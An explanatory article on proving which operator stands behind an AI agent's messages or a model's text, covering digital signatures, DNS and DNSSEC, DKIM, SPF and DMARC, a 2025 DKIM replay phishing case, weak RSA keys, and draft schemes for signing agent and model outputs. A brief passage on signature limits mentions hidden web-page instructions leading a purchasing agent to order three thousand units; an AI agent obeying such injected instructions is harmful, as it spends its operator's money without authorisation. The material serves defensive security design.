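# Tying AI outputs and agent messages to a named operator with DNS records and signing keys

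## Digital signatures, domain names and the parties behind an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, such as answering customers, buying goods or calling other companies' software, with little or no human input at each step. A message alone doesn't prove which agent sent it, because anyone could have written the same text. Several proposals, most of them from 2025 and 2026, address this with digital signatures and domain names. The party responsible for the agent signs the agent's messages with a secret key and publishes the matching public key under its own internet domain, where recipients can look it up. Email has worked this way for years, through a scheme called DKIM.

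Suppose a manufacturer, Acme, runs a purchasing agent under the name purchasing.acmecorp.example. The name comes from *DNS-Anchored Identity Discovery for Autonomous Agents* (Noss and Jeftovic, 2026), in which the agent orders three units of an item, X-42, through a supplier's web interface. Here, the agent places the same order by email. An employee tells it that stock of X-42 is low. The agent passes the message to a language model that another company runs on its own servers, gets back the text of an order, and sends it to the supplier. The email's From line names Acme, but a sender can type any name there.

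The operator, the organisation that deploys and controls the agent, is the natural party to hold answerable for the order. Here that is Acme, which chose the model, gave the agent its mailbox and budget, and can switch it off. The employee is the user. The model provider, the company that runs the model, produced nearly every word of the order, but it has no dealings with the supplier and cannot tell whether Acme needs the part. The agent itself is software that may hold a key, but the supplier cannot invoice it or take it to court.

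That question is harder to answer if Acme rents its agent from a platform. Ihsanullah (2026), in *DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)*, defines an "accountable entity" as the party that registered the agent, is responsible for its behaviour and can revoke it, and separates that role from control of the running software. Where a platform hosts agents for its users, DNSid treats the platform as accountable, and the platform's internal records are used to trace the individual customer. Noss and Jeftovic define the operator as whoever deploys and controls the agent, which could well be Acme in this case. The definition used determines whose name a supplier finds when it looks up the agent, but neither definition settles legal liability.

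### Hashes, keys and signatures

Most signature schemes begin with a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length called the message digest. The US government's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (NIST, 2023) lists two properties that a hash function should have. It should be infeasible to find an input that yields a digest chosen in advance, or to find two different inputs with the same digest. A digest can therefore stand in for the whole message, and changing "three units" to "thirty units" in the message changes the digest.

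Acme also needs a key pair, two values that its software generates together. Acme keeps the private key secret. It can give the public key to anyone, because working back from the public key to the private one should be infeasible. Signing and verifying then go as follows:

1. Acme's software computes the digest of the order.
2. It feeds the digest and the private key into a signing algorithm, which returns the signature, a short string of bytes.
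3. It sends the order and the signature together.
4. The supplier's software computes the digest of the order as it arrived.
5. It feeds that digest, the signature and Acme's public key into a verification algorithm, which returns yes or no.

(Ed25519, the algorithm that Noss and Jeftovic require, takes the message itself as its input instead of a digest. The logic is the same.)

A passing check means only that a holder of the private key matching this public key signed these bytes. If anyone alters the order on the way, the check fails. The supplier can also show the signature to a third party as evidence. This property is called non-repudiation. A shared password would not provide such evidence, because the supplier would know it too and could have written the order itself.

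Checking a signature mathematically does not identify the holder of the key. In NIST's example, anyone can generate a key pair, sign a message and claim that the signer was the President of the United States. The standard therefore distinguishes verifying a signature, which is the mathematical check, from validating it, which also requires assurance that the claimed signer owns the key pair and possesses the private key. Without assurance of possession, a rival could register Acme's public key as its own and claim to be the source of Acme's orders.

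More than one party can also hold the same private key. A thief who copies Acme's key can produce signatures that pass the same checks as Acme's own. NIST warns that if a third party generates the key pair for the owner, the owner has to trust that party not to sign in the owner's name. The same trust is needed when a platform creates and stores the keys of the agents it hosts.

A valid signature also doesn't make the content true or the act permitted. The signature would still verify if the model had invented the price in the order, if the agent had overspent its budget, or if hidden instructions on a web page had led it to order three thousand units. It would also verify if somebody sent the order a second time, which is known as replay, so the signed bytes need to include a detail that the supplier checks, such as a date or an order number. The scheme also depends on the algorithm staying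 secure, and NIST does not expect the algorithms in its 2023 standard to resist a large quantum computer.

### From a domain name to a public key

The supplier needs a trustworthy way to learn which public key is Acme's. The proposals use the Domain Name System (DNS), the worldwide directory where computers look up network addresses and other data by name. *DNS Terminology* (Hoffman and Fujiwara, 2024) defines a domain name as an ordered list of labels. The hierarchy in purchasing.acmecorp.example runs from right to left, from the top-level domain "example" through "acmecorp" to "purchasing". The domain "example" is reserved for illustrations, and a real company would have something like "com". The root, an empty label that people rarely write, is above every top-level domain.

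Each level delegates control of the one below it. The root's servers point to the servers for the top-level domain, which point to those for acmecorp.example, and Acme can create whatever names it likes beneath that. Acme got its name from a registrar, a company that checks whether a name is free and enters it with the registry that manages the top-level domain.

A name can carry records of several types. Some hold addresses. A TXT record holds free text, and the domain's owner can use it for a key:

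```
_agentid.purchasing.acmecorp.example. 300 IN TXT "v=gm1; k=ed25519; p=..."
```

This record is from Noss and Jeftovic's example. The label with the underscore keeps it separate from other uses of the domain. The quoted text gives the format version, the algorithm and the public key, which is omitted here.

To fetch the record, the supplier's software asks a resolver, a server that does lookups for many clients. According to Rose, Liu and Gibson's *Secure Domain Name System (DNS) Deployment Guide* (2026), a resolver with no relevant records stored starts at a root server, which refers it to the servers of the top-level domain. Those servers refer it to Acme's servers, which return the record.

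The resolver then keeps a copy for the time to live (TTL) set in the record, which is 300 seconds in the example. Caching avoids repeating the full lookup for every query, but it also delays changes to the record. If Acme discovers at noon that a thief has its key and deletes the record at once, a resolver that fetched the record at 11:59 can keep giving out the old key until 12:04. For most DNS data, Rose and colleagues recommend a TTL between 30 minutes and a day, with lower values for records that are likely to change. A one-day TTL would leave the stolen key usable until almost noon the next day. They add that not all clients strictly obey TTLs, so Acme can't fully rely on the five-minute limit.

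Plain DNS has a worse weakness: its answers carry no proof of origin. An attacker who guesses the identifying number of a resolver's query, and gets a forged reply in before the real one, can plant a false key in the resolver's cache. Every client of that resolver then receives the false key. DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC) address this by signing DNS records. Acme signs its records and publishes the matching public key in DNS, the parent domain signs a fingerprint of that key, and the root does the same for the parent. A resolver that already has the root's public key, its trust anchor, can check every link from the root down to the TXT record and reject an altered answer.

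DNSSEC helps assure the supplier that the record is the one published for the domain. It does not hide the query or the answer from eavesdroppers. It also does not protect against an intruder who takes over Acme's account with its DNS host and publishes a new key, because the host may sign that record like any other. Nor does it stop a stranger from registering the look-alike name acme-corp.example and signing everything correctly. DNSSEC works only where Acme has signed its domain and the supplier's resolver checks the signatures, which is far from universal.

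### Certificates and key files on the web

Acme could instead put the public key in a file on its web server and rely on HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic using a protocol called Transport Layer Security (TLS). When a program connects over HTTPS, the server presents a TLS certificate, which is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a particular public key belongs to a particular domain. The server proves that it holds the matching private key, and the program checks the authority's signature against its list of trusted authorities. The supplier then knows that the file came from the server for acmecorp.example and that nobody changed it in transit.

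The authority must first check that the applicant controls the domain. Let's Encrypt's *Challenge Types* describes how one authority does this. Let's Encrypt issues a token, and the applicant either places a file containing the token at a set address on the domain's web server or puts a value derived from the token in a TXT record under the domain. Neither test reveals who the applicant is.

Both tests involve a DNS lookup, so a key file on the web is still exposed to the weaknesses of DNS. An attacker who forges a DNS answer at the right moment could obtain a genuine certificate. Since 15 March 2026, the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-085v2* (2025), adopted jointly by certificate authorities and browser makers, has required the authorities to validate DNSSEC in these lookups wherever a domain uses it. The ballot text describes DNSSEC adoption among domains with certificates as fairly low,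 so the rule changes nothing for most of them.

A certificate can also become outdated, because it records what the authority found on the day of issue and the domain may change hands a week later. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) shortens the maximum lifetime in steps for this reason. The old limit was 398 days. DigiCert, a certificate authority, lists new limits of 200 days for certificates issued from 15 March 2026, 100 days from March 2027 and 47 days from March 2029. An authority can also revoke a certificate before it expires, announcing that nobody should accept it. The ballot's proposers thought it untenable to rely on revocation alone, because the status checks are slow, sometimes time out, and work only if several parties act promptly.

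The choice between a TXT record and a key file (or key directory, when it lists several keys) changes whom the supplier has to trust. A TXT record needs no web server, and the supplier depends only on DNS, but without DNSSEC the DNS answer is unauthenticated. With a key file, the supplier also depends on the certificate authorities and on everyone who can edit Acme's website. Key size also matters because DNS answers work best when they are small. An Ed25519 public key takes 32 bytes, while public keys for ML-DSA, one of the newer algorithms meant to resist quantum computers, take more than a thousand.

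Noss and Jeftovic's scheme, Groundmark, puts the key in DNS and requires DNSSEC. Ihsanullah's scheme keeps the keys in web files and puts only pointers to them in DNS, partly so that operators can change algorithms more easily. It recommends DNSSEC but does not require it in the basic version.

### Authentication, attribution and authorisation

Once the supplier has found the key by either route and verified the signature on the order, it has authenticated the sender, meaning it knows the message came from a party able to use the key published for purchasing.acmecorp.example. Attribution means linking the order to the party responsible for it, which also requires connecting the domain with a company. A supplier that has traded with Acme at that domain for ten years can already do this, but one that has never heard of Acme has verified only a domain name. Noss and Jeftovic state that an agent's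 key in DNS does not by itself link the operator to a legal person. They leave that to optional attestations, which are signed statements from a third party that has checked the link. The registrar may know who registered the domain, but Ihsanullah notes that obtaining the name may require legal process.

Authorisation is permission to do a particular thing, such as ordering three thousand units on Acme's account. It depends on the limits Acme set for the agent and the terms the supplier has agreed to, neither of which is in a record containing a public key. Ihsanullah puts ownership, authentication and authorisation in separate layers of an agent system and limits DNSid to ownership. The draft also doesn't address whether the accountable entity is trustworthy, and a fraudster can register a domain, publish a key and correctly sign orders that they never pay for.

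### The status of the proposals

Groundmark and DNSid are Internet-Drafts, as are most of the schemes for signing what agents send. An Internet-Draft is a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that develops many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF's finished documents appear in a numbered series called RFCs. According to the IETF's *Internet-Drafts* page, anyone can write a draft, the opinions in it are its writers' alone, and it has no formal status. It may gain some standing if a working group adopts it or the IETF approves it as an RFC. The IETF deliberately lets anyone submit a draft so that other engineers can read and criticise a design before it is settled.

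A draft expires after six months unless its authors replace it. Noss and Jeftovic dated the first version of Groundmark 24 May 2026, with an expiry date of 25 November, and the June version of DNSid expires on 31 December 2026. Both drafts came from individuals, not a working group. Groundmark lists its intended status as experimental, and DNSid lists standards track. The intended status is what the authors hope for and doesn't commit the IETF to anything.

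Jeftovic works at easyDNS and Ihsanullah at Identity Digital, both domain name companies. Ihsanullah's draft states that DNSid's governance benefits are strongest when every agent has its own registered domain. That may well be correct, but it would also lead to many more domain sales.

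## DKIM: how email ties a message to a domain

DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) has been an IETF standard since 2007, and several of the agent proposals copy its design. The sender's mail server signs each outgoing message, and the recipient's server usually checks the signature before the recipient sees the message.

### One signed email

Suppose Acme's agent sends its order for three units of X-42 from purchasing@acmecorp.example. Before the email leaves, Acme's mail server adds a field to the header, the block at the top of every message that also holds From, To and Subject:

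```
DKIM-Signature: v=1; a=rsa-sha256; c=relaxed/relaxed;
  d=acmecorp.example; s=mail2026;
  h=from:to:subject:date:message-id; bh=...; b=...
```

The d= tag names the signing domain, and s= gives the selector, a label for one of that domain's keys. The a= tag means that the server used the hash function SHA-256 and the signature algorithm RSA. The server computes the two long values, which the example omits, as follows:

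1. It evens out the spacing in the message body, so that trivial changes on the way do no harm, and puts a hash of the result in bh=.
2. It takes the header fields listed in h=, adds the DKIM-Signature field itself with b= still empty, and signs all of this with Acme's private key. The signature goes in b=.

The body hash is among the signed data, so one signature protects the listed header fields and the whole body, including attachments. The supplier's server then does the following:

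1. It joins the selector and the domain into the name mail2026._domainkey.acmecorp.example and asks DNS for the TXT record there, which holds the public key.
2. It hashes the body as it arrived and compares the result with bh=.
3. It checks b= against the public key and the listed header fields.

The signature doesn't protect header fields missing from h=. The optional l= tag limits the hash to the first part of the body, so anyone can add text to the end of the message without breaking the signature.

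DKIM also doesn't sign the envelope, the sender and recipient addresses that mail servers give each other during delivery. These can differ from the From and To lines. For example, a blind-copied recipient's address is in the envelope but not in the header.

Selectors let a domain use several keys at once. Acme can give the company that sends its newsletter a separate key, or replace its own key by publishing a new one under a new selector and deleting the old one after all mail signed with it has arrived. Gmail has named selectors by date, as in 20230601._domainkey.gmail.com. *The DKIM Public Key Archive*, which gives this example, describes a project that collected about a million DKIM keys. The project needed the selectors first, because DNS answers queries for exact names and doesn't list the keys under a domain.

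### SPF, DMARC and mail without a signature

A forger who writes to the supplier in Acme's name can leave the signature out, and DKIM alone gives the supplier no way to tell that there should have been one. An unsigned message has no selector, so the supplier's server can't look up a key or find out whether Acme normally signs its mail. A broken signature is hardly more informative, because mailing lists often break valid ones by adding a footer or changing the subject line. The DKIM standard advises receivers to treat a message with only a broken signature like an unsigned one.

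Acme can publish two more TXT records to help with this:

```
acmecorp.example.         TXT "v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 -all"
_dmarc.acmecorp.example.  TXT "v=DMARC1; p=reject;
                               rua=mailto:reports@acmecorp.example"
```

The first, for the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), lists the servers that may send mail for the domain, in this case only the one at 192.0.2.10. The supplier's server checks whether the address of the machine delivering the message is on this list. SPF checks the domain in the envelope's sender address, which readers rarely see, so a forger can pass SPF with their own domain and still write Acme's name in the From line. SPF also tends to fail for legitimate mail forwarded through another server.

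The second record is for DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance), which ties both checks to the From line. A message passes DMARC if SPF or DKIM succeeds for the domain in that line or, by default, for another domain of the same organisation, such as mail.acmecorp.example. If neither does, Acme uses the p= value to ask the receiver to deliver the message anyway (none), treat it as suspicious (quarantine) or refuse it (reject). Receivers can send reports on the results to the address in rua=.

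The DMARC record is always at the same name, so the supplier can find it without a selector. Once Acme publishes p=reject there, the supplier has reason to reject an unsigned order from an unlisted server, because Acme has announced that its real mail would pass.

An unsigned message from Acme's listed server would still pass DMARC, which needs only one of the two checks to succeed. A promise to sign everything would be stricter. *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) lets model providers make such a promise for the text they serve. Flores argues that without it, an attacker who strips a signature gets the same treatment as a provider that never signed.

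Many domains publish a DMARC record because the large mailbox providers require one. TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) dates Gmail's rule for senders of more than 5,000 messages a day to 1 February 2024 and a similar rule at Outlook.com to 5 May 2025. Both providers accept p=none, a policy under which the domain owner requests no action when a forged message fails the DMARC check. In the third quarter of 2026, only 5.26% of the messages that Cloudflare's email security service scanned came from domains with no DMARC policy, but that figure overstates the protection because the remaining messages include those from domains with p=none.

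### A phishing email with Google's signature

In April 2025, Nick Johnson, the lead developer of the Ethereum Name Service, received what looked like a security alert from Google about a subpoena for the contents of his Google account. According to Malwarebytes' *All Gmail users at risk from clever replay attack* (2025), a link in the email led to a convincing copy of Google's support portal on sites.google.com, where anyone can build a page. The email had a valid DKIM signature from accounts.google.com.

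The attackers had not stolen Google's key. Slavin, in *Phishers abuse Google sites and DKIM replay to send fake emails*, describes how they got Google to sign their text:

1. They registered a domain and opened a Google account with an address there.
2. They set up an app that could request access to Google accounts, and typed the entire phishing message into the field for the app's name.
3. They triggered one of Google's automatic security alerts. Google's system inserted the app's name into the alert, signed it and sent it to the attackers' own address.
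4. They forwarded the alert through Outlook and a mail relay of their own, without changing anything the signature covered.

DKIM passed because Google really had signed the message. DMARC also passed, because the From line named google.com and the signature named accounts.google.com, which belong to the same organisation. SPF could not link the attackers' relay to Google, but the DKIM match was enough for DMARC. The only sign that the message had been redirected was that Google had addressed it to the attackers, while the envelope, which the signature didn't cover, was later addressed to Johnson. Johnson's mail server could not treat that mismatch as proof of fraud, since blind copies and mailing lists produce the same one.

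This is a replay, and the IETF's DKIM working group is designing a successor partly to deal with it. In *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026), each server that handles a message adds a signature, which also covers the envelope addresses the server used and the time. If a server changes the message, it includes a "recipe" for undoing the change, so later servers can reconstruct the earlier version and check its signature. The signatures form a chain of custody from the originator to the recipient. The working group has adopted the draft, and its ninth revision, dated 1 November 2026, expires on 5 May 2027. Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana work at Yahoo, Google and Fastmail.

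Under DKIM2, Google's signature would have named the attackers' address as the recipient. To forward the message to Johnson without breaking the chain, the attackers would have had to sign it with a domain of their own. Johnson's server could then have judged the message partly by the reputation of that domain, which was new. *DKIM2 Deployment Profile* (2026), an individual draft, expresses reservations about the recipes for message bodies but accepts that signing the envelope addresses is enough to counter the main threats.

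However, DKIM2 would not have stopped Google from signing a stranger's words. An agent that copies text from customers or web pages into its signed replies has the same weakness, and fixing it depends on what the operator allows into a signed message.

### Signatures on leaked mail

A DKIM signature is needed only until the receiving server checks it, usually within seconds. But the signature stays in the stored message, so anyone who later obtains a copy can repeat the check.

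This became important in October 2016, when WikiLeaks began publishing emails stolen from the Gmail account of John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. Members of the campaign declined to confirm that the emails were genuine and suggested that some might be doctored. That month the security researcher Robert Graham showed that readers could check many of the messages themselves, because their signatures still verified against the public keys in DNS. Neither WikiLeaks nor the thieves could have changed the signed text of those messages without access to the signing domain's private key. The method works best on received mail, because the server adds the signature when it sends a message, and the copy in the sender's "sent" folder usually doesn't have one.

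Deleting an old public key from DNS does not prevent others from verifying old signatures if someone has saved a copy of the key. *The DKIM Public Key Archive* used a collection of saved keys to verify old leaks.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, argued in a November 2020 blog post that email providers had created this lasting proof by accident and should undo it. He asked Google to replace its DKIM keys regularly and publish the old private keys. Anyone could then sign a made-up email with an old key and backdate it to when that key was in use. A valid signature on a stolen email would no longer show that the email was real, so a thief would have less to sell or use for blackmail. Spam filtering would hardly suffer, since servers check signatures when mail arrives and a provider could wait a few weeks before publishing.

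The idea came up again in a January 2025 online discussion of *Cracking a 512-bit DKIM key for less than $8 in the cloud*. One participant defended it, arguing that only the receiving server needs assurance, and only at delivery. Another objected that deniability is at odds with how people use email. Many people keep email as a record of what others agreed to, and a victim of fraud or harassment may want to prove what they received. The public also had an interest in knowing whether the Podesta emails were authentic, although journalists had ways to authenticate leaks long before DKIM.

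Publishing the keys would not fully restore deniability either. Someone who obtained a trusted timestamp for a signed email before the key was published could still show that the signature came first.

Green's argument is strongest for private letters, whose writers never chose to sign anything. It is weaker for Acme's purchase order, because the supplier may need the signature months later to show that Acme placed it. The designers of a scheme for agents have to state whether old signatures should remain usable as evidence, because a signature that becomes worthless after a month can't help resolve a later dispute.

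### Short RSA keys

The security of RSA depends on the length of the key. An RSA public key contains a very large number, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can factor the number into those primes can compute the private key.

In 2012, Zachary Harris, a mathematician in Florida, noticed that Google was signing its mail with a 512-bit key, although the DKIM standard called for at least 1,024 bits. Harris could not believe that Google would be so careless and thought the key was a hidden recruiting test, according to a news report that Muffett quotes in *How to make a security geek feel very old*. He cracked the key in less than 72 hours, according to Virus Bulletin's *Weak cryptography keys allow others to add valid DKIM signatures* (2012), and then used it to send a spoofed email to Google's founders.

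Receiving servers accepted such keys because the rules allowed it. *Most DKIM keys seen in 2021 were 2K RSA* (2022) reports that the original standard set the 1,024-bit minimum only for "long-lived keys" and required receivers to support shorter ones. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, pointed out in its note on the problem that the revised standard still didn't tell receivers to reject these shorter keys.

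The IETF tightened the rules in 2018. Signers must now use keys of at least 1,024 bits and should use 2,048, and receivers must not accept keys under 1,024. In late 2024, the software developer Andreas Wulf and colleagues cracked a 512-bit key on a rented cloud server for about 8 euros and sent a forged email with it. Some receivers had not complied with the new rules, and Yahoo, Tuta and Mailfence delivered the forgery, according to Strotmann in *Emails*.

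In *How widely supported are Ed25519 DKIM keys*, Misle (2026) found that 6 of 19 mailbox providers still accepted 512-bit signatures, although Yahoo and Tuta were rejecting short keys by April 2026. If a domain still publishes a 512-bit key, almost anyone can forge its signature on mail to the providers that accept them.

Few domains use DKIM keys shorter than the 1,024-bit minimum. SIDN's *Outdated DKIM keys are easy to crack* reports that of 476,617 DKIM records in Wulf's mid-2024 survey of the million most visited domains, 1,726 had shorter keys, or about 0.4%. Many more domains use exactly 1,024 bits. Strotmann reports that almost half of the keys in the survey had 1,024 bits or fewer, so more than 200,000 popular domains were using 1,024-bit RSA.

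Other counts differ. *Most DKIM keys seen in 2021 were 2K RSA* reports about twice as many 2,048-bit keys as 1,024-bit ones, while *16 years of CVE-2008-0166*, about an old flaw in key generation, reports that most keys were 1,024-bit. Counts of keys seen in DNS traffic can differ from counts of keys at popular domains, but all these sources found 1,024-bit keys in wide use.

Convenience explains much of the continued use of 1,024-bit keys. PowerDMARC's *DKIM Key Length* notes that common hosting software still generates them by default. A 2,048-bit key also exceeds the 255-byte limit for a single string in a TXT record, so the administrator has to split it. If they split it incorrectly, mail still goes out but the signatures fail.

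Ed25519 keys are much shorter and would avoid the problem, but Misle found that Gmail, Microsoft 365 and Yahoo do not validate them. A new scheme such as Groundmark can require Ed25519 because it has no older software to support.

### Google DeepMind's results on 1,024-bit RSA

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published two results that reduce the resources needed to attack 1,024-bit RSA keys. Kovacs (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

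In September, a group carried out an attack that forges a signature without revealing the private key. The underlying idea dates from 2007, as Schneier explains in *Entries Tagged "RSA"*. Antipov (2026) reports in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that two of DeepMind's AI agents repeated the attack in 3.2 days, compared with five months for the first group. They reduced the work from 1,380 core-years to 391 (a core-year is one processor core running for a year). Most of the gain came from better code and organisation, not new mathematics.

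The attack hardly applies to DKIM. The attacker must first get the signing system to process about four billion chosen values. A DKIM signer hashes each message itself, so someone who only sends mail through it can't choose the value that goes into RSA. Antipov states that the attack does not work in that situation.

If a company keeps its key in a separate device that signs hashes sent by the mail server, an intruder on the server could query the device directly. But DKIM's SHA-256 hashes fill only 32 bytes of the 128-byte block that RSA signs. The rest is fixed padding, which hinders the attack unless the attacker controls at least 65 bytes. DeepMind estimates that its new method is about 1,600 times faster than the earlier algorithm for 32-byte hashes, but nobody has yet run it on keys of a realistic size.

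DeepMind's other result concerns factoring, which does threaten DKIM because an attacker needs only the public key, which every domain publishes. The researchers estimate that factoring a single 1,024-bit key would take between 500,000 and a million core-years. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) puts the cost of renting that much computing at about $30 million. It gives a cost of roughly $400,000 for RSA-260, an 862-bit number that a team at the AI company Cognition factored in September 2026.

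DeepMind's method would reuse much of the work across keys. The preparation would cost about as much as factoring one key, and each further key would then be about 30 times cheaper. If that ratio and the $30 million estimate hold, an attacker could break a hundred keys for about $130 million instead of $3 billion. The saving is still theoretical because the researchers derived it from a mathematical model and have not implemented the algorithm.

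A government might spend a million dollars on one domain's key, but ordinary phishers will not when they can register a look-alike domain for a few dollars. McPherrin (2026), in *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, knows of nobody who has factored a 1,024-bit key but considers it possible for a government. He
 notes that web certificates stopped using keys of that length more than a decade ago. The sensible response for a domain that still uses one is to publish a 2,048-bit key under a new selector, sign with that key, and delete the old record. All 19 providers in Misle's test accepted even 4,096-bit keys.

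Changing keys protects future mail, but it doesn't preserve the value of old signatures as evidence. A government that factored a retired 1,024-bit key could write an email, date it to the years when the key was in use, and slip it into a genuine leak, where its signature would verify like the others. If everyone could do this, such signatures would lose their value as proof, much as Green proposed. Forgeries are more dangerous while only a few can make them and the public still trusts the signatures.

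### The domain and the writer

Even with a strong key and no replay, DKIM identifies a domain, not a person. Clayton and colleagues define the signing domain as one that may belong to the author's organisation, a company hired to deliver the mail, a mailing list or some other party that handled the message. These parties have in common only that they had access to the full contents and could sign.

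A valid signature on a Gmail message means that Google's servers handled it, and Google knows only which account sent it. The account's owner, an assistant with the password or a thief may have typed the message. Likewise, the header on Acme's order looks the same whether an employee wrote the order, the agent generated it or an intruder sent it from the agent's mailbox. Only Acme's own records could be used to determine which of these happened.

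## Signing the text that a model provider serves

A DKIM signature on Acme's order doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote it. The company that runs the model could sign each answer before sending it, so that anyone who later received the text could check where it came from.

Two proposals from 2026 describe how a model provider might sign the text it serves. *Sign your outputs*, a March blog post by meawoppl, sketches a scheme built from DNS and ordinary web certificates. Flores submitted the other proposal, the AIDP draft, to the IETF on 3 August and replaced it four days later with *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026). The new version fixes several weaknesses and changes the name because another draft already used the acronym AIDP. It is an individual draft that expires on 8 February 2027.

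### One key for each model

In meawoppl's scheme, an AI laboratory creates a name for each model under its own domain and publishes that model's public key there. The post uses Anthropic as its example:

```
claude-opus-4.models.anthropic.com. IN TXT "v=llmsig1; k=ed25519; p=..."
```

Anthropic has no such scheme in operation. If it did, it would return a short signed record with every answer, along these lines:

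```
{
  "model": "claude-opus-4",
  "input_hash": "sha256:7be1...",
  "output_hash": "sha256:09ac...",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-30T09:15:04Z",
  "request_id": "req_7731",
  "token_count": {"input": 420, "output": 12}
}
```

The record contains hashes of the prompt and the answer instead of the texts, so a customer can show it to others without revealing either text. If the customer later discloses one of the texts, anyone can hash it and compare the result with the hash in the record.

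The laboratory acts as its own certificate authority. Its root key signs an intermediate key, which signs a certificate for each model. The verifier then makes three checks:

1. It follows the chain of certificates from the model up to the laboratory's root.
2. It confirms that the name in the model's certificate matches the model's name in DNS.
3. It verifies the signature on the record, and compares the hashes with any text the customer has disclosed.

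Old keys stay in DNS under dated names, so that people can still check old signatures.

A standard would need more detail than this. The verifier has to get the root certificate from the laboratory's domain, not from the certificate chain sent with the message, because a forger can make a whole chain with Anthropic's name on it. The post also doesn't specify which bytes count as the input. An agent's prompt usually contains standing instructions and earlier messages as well as the latest request, and a single hash of it all would force Acme to disclose everything to prove any part.

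### The AIRP seal

Flores specifies the signed bytes exactly. Suppose the model answers Acme's agent with the sentence "Please supply three units of X-42." The provider would sign something like this:

```
airp-seal/v1
register-entry:provider.example.entry
selector:key-2026b
alg:ed25519
model:example-model-4-20260601
provider:provider.example
exchange-id:9fQ2...
request-digest:sha-256=Xb71...
signed-at:2026-11-30T09:15:04Z
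content-length:34

Please supply three units of X-42.
```

The first two fields after the version line help the verifier find the right key. The exchange identifier is a random value that Acme's software creates for each request and the provider copies into its reply. The request digest is a hash of the request as the provider received it. The provider sends these fields and the signature, together called the seal, with the answer.

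The first version lacked both the exchange identifier and the request digest. Without them, an attacker could replay an old sealed answer for up to an hour, or alter the question. If Acme asked whether one supplier was reliable, an attacker in the middle could substitute another supplier's name and pass back a genuine, sealed answer about the wrong company. Acme's software can now compare the digest with the request it sent. The draft calls for reporting a mismatch but not rejecting the answer because of it, since legitimate intermediaries often add instructions to a prompt.

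Chat services usually stream an answer piece by piece, so the provider can't sign the whole text until the answer is complete. A streamed answer therefore gets two seals. The pre-seal arrives before the text and has the same fields except the content, which lets the software reject a wrong provider or an unregistered model before it displays any text. The terminal seal follows the last piece and covers the whole text. The verifier must reject anything that arrives after this seal, or an attacker could add unsigned words to the end of a verified answer.

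### The register, the DNS record and the checks

The keys themselves are in a register, a signed file published by a third party called the registrar. Each entry lists a provider's public keys, its models, the web addresses it serves them from, and whether it promises to seal every answer. The provider links its domain to its entry with a TXT record:

```
_airp.provider.example. IN TXT "v=airp1; p=all; k=Hc4t...;
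  e=provider.example.entry; r=https://registrar.example/list"
```

Here e= names the entry, r= gives the address of the register, p= states the sealing policy, and k= is a hash of the provider's keys. (In the first version the label was _aidp and there was no k= tag.) Acme's software, the verifier in this design, works through nine checks in order:

1. It looks up the record of the provider it meant to contact, fetches that provider's entry, and compares the keys in the entry with k=.
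2. It rejects the answer if the registrar has revoked the entry.
3. If the seal is missing, it rejects the answer under a policy of "all" and reports it as unsealed under "none".
4. It checks that the signing time is within 300 seconds of the answer's arrival.
5. It finds the key that the selector names, confirms that the key is still acceptable, and verifies the signature.
6. It compares the provider's name in the seal with the name in the entry.
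7. It confirms that the entry lists the model.
8. It confirms that the entry lists the web address it contacted. If the address is missing but the signature is valid, it reports the answer as relayed.
9. It compares the request digest with its own copy of the request.

It must also reject a seal with an exchange identifier other than the one it sent.

The "relayed" result is for routers, companies that pass requests on to several model providers. A dishonest router might charge for an expensive model and use a cheap one. If it forwards the provider's genuine seal, the customer can read the cheap model's name there. However, none of the nine checks compares that name with the model the customer asked for, so the customer's software has to do this.

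### Starting from the intended provider

A DKIM verifier takes the signing domain from the message, and DMARC later compares it with the From line. AIRP has no equivalent check, so its verifier has to start with the provider named in the verifier's own settings.

Suppose Acme's software calls provider.example, and an attacker replies with text that other.example has sealed. If the software looked up the provider named in the seal, it would find a properly registered company with a matching key and accept the signature. If it looks up provider.example first, it finds a different entry and rejects the answer. Flores reasons that when a signed object specifies the authority used to check it, the check proves only that the object is consistent with itself.

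The rule also limits who can use the scheme. Acme's supplier never contacted a model provider, so it has no intended provider to start from, and it lacks the original request and the exchange identifier. Flores accepts that an outsider who receives a sealed text learns only that the provider served those bytes in some exchange.

### Missing seals

An attacker who can alter traffic between Acme and the provider could change the answer and delete the seal. A policy of "all" makes this downgrade detectable, because a genuine answer would have a seal.

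The attacker might then try to hide the policy by blocking the DNS lookup. If the lookup fails, the verifier uses the policy in the register. If DNS and the register disagree, the verifier applies "all". Flores also advises verifiers to remember each provider's policy and to be suspicious of a change from "all" to "none".

A provider can safely declare "all" only when all its servers seal every reply, because customers would treat any unsealed reply as an attack. Large providers would probably declare "none" while they introduced sealing, and until they changed it, an attacker could remove seals without contradicting the declaration.

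### Forging a register entry

A thief who stole the registrar's key could sign a register containing false entries. Flores argued in the first version that the thief would also need to control the provider's DNS, since the TXT record determines which entry and which register the verifier uses.

In the first version, a thief with the registrar's key could write a new entry under the provider's existing identifier and fill it with the thief's own keys. The TXT record would still point to the entry, and the registrar's signature would be valid. The k= tag in the second version prevents this, because the false keys would not match the hash in the provider's DNS record. The thief now also needs a way to change that record.

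The protection still depends on the DNS lookup. The draft doesn't require DNSSEC, so a thief who could feed one verifier a forged DNS answer could supply a matching k= value without access to the provider's account. If the thief only blocked the lookup, the verifier couldn't confirm the entry and would have to rely on the registrar's signature alone. Flores recommends treating the disappearance of a known k= tag as a warning sign.

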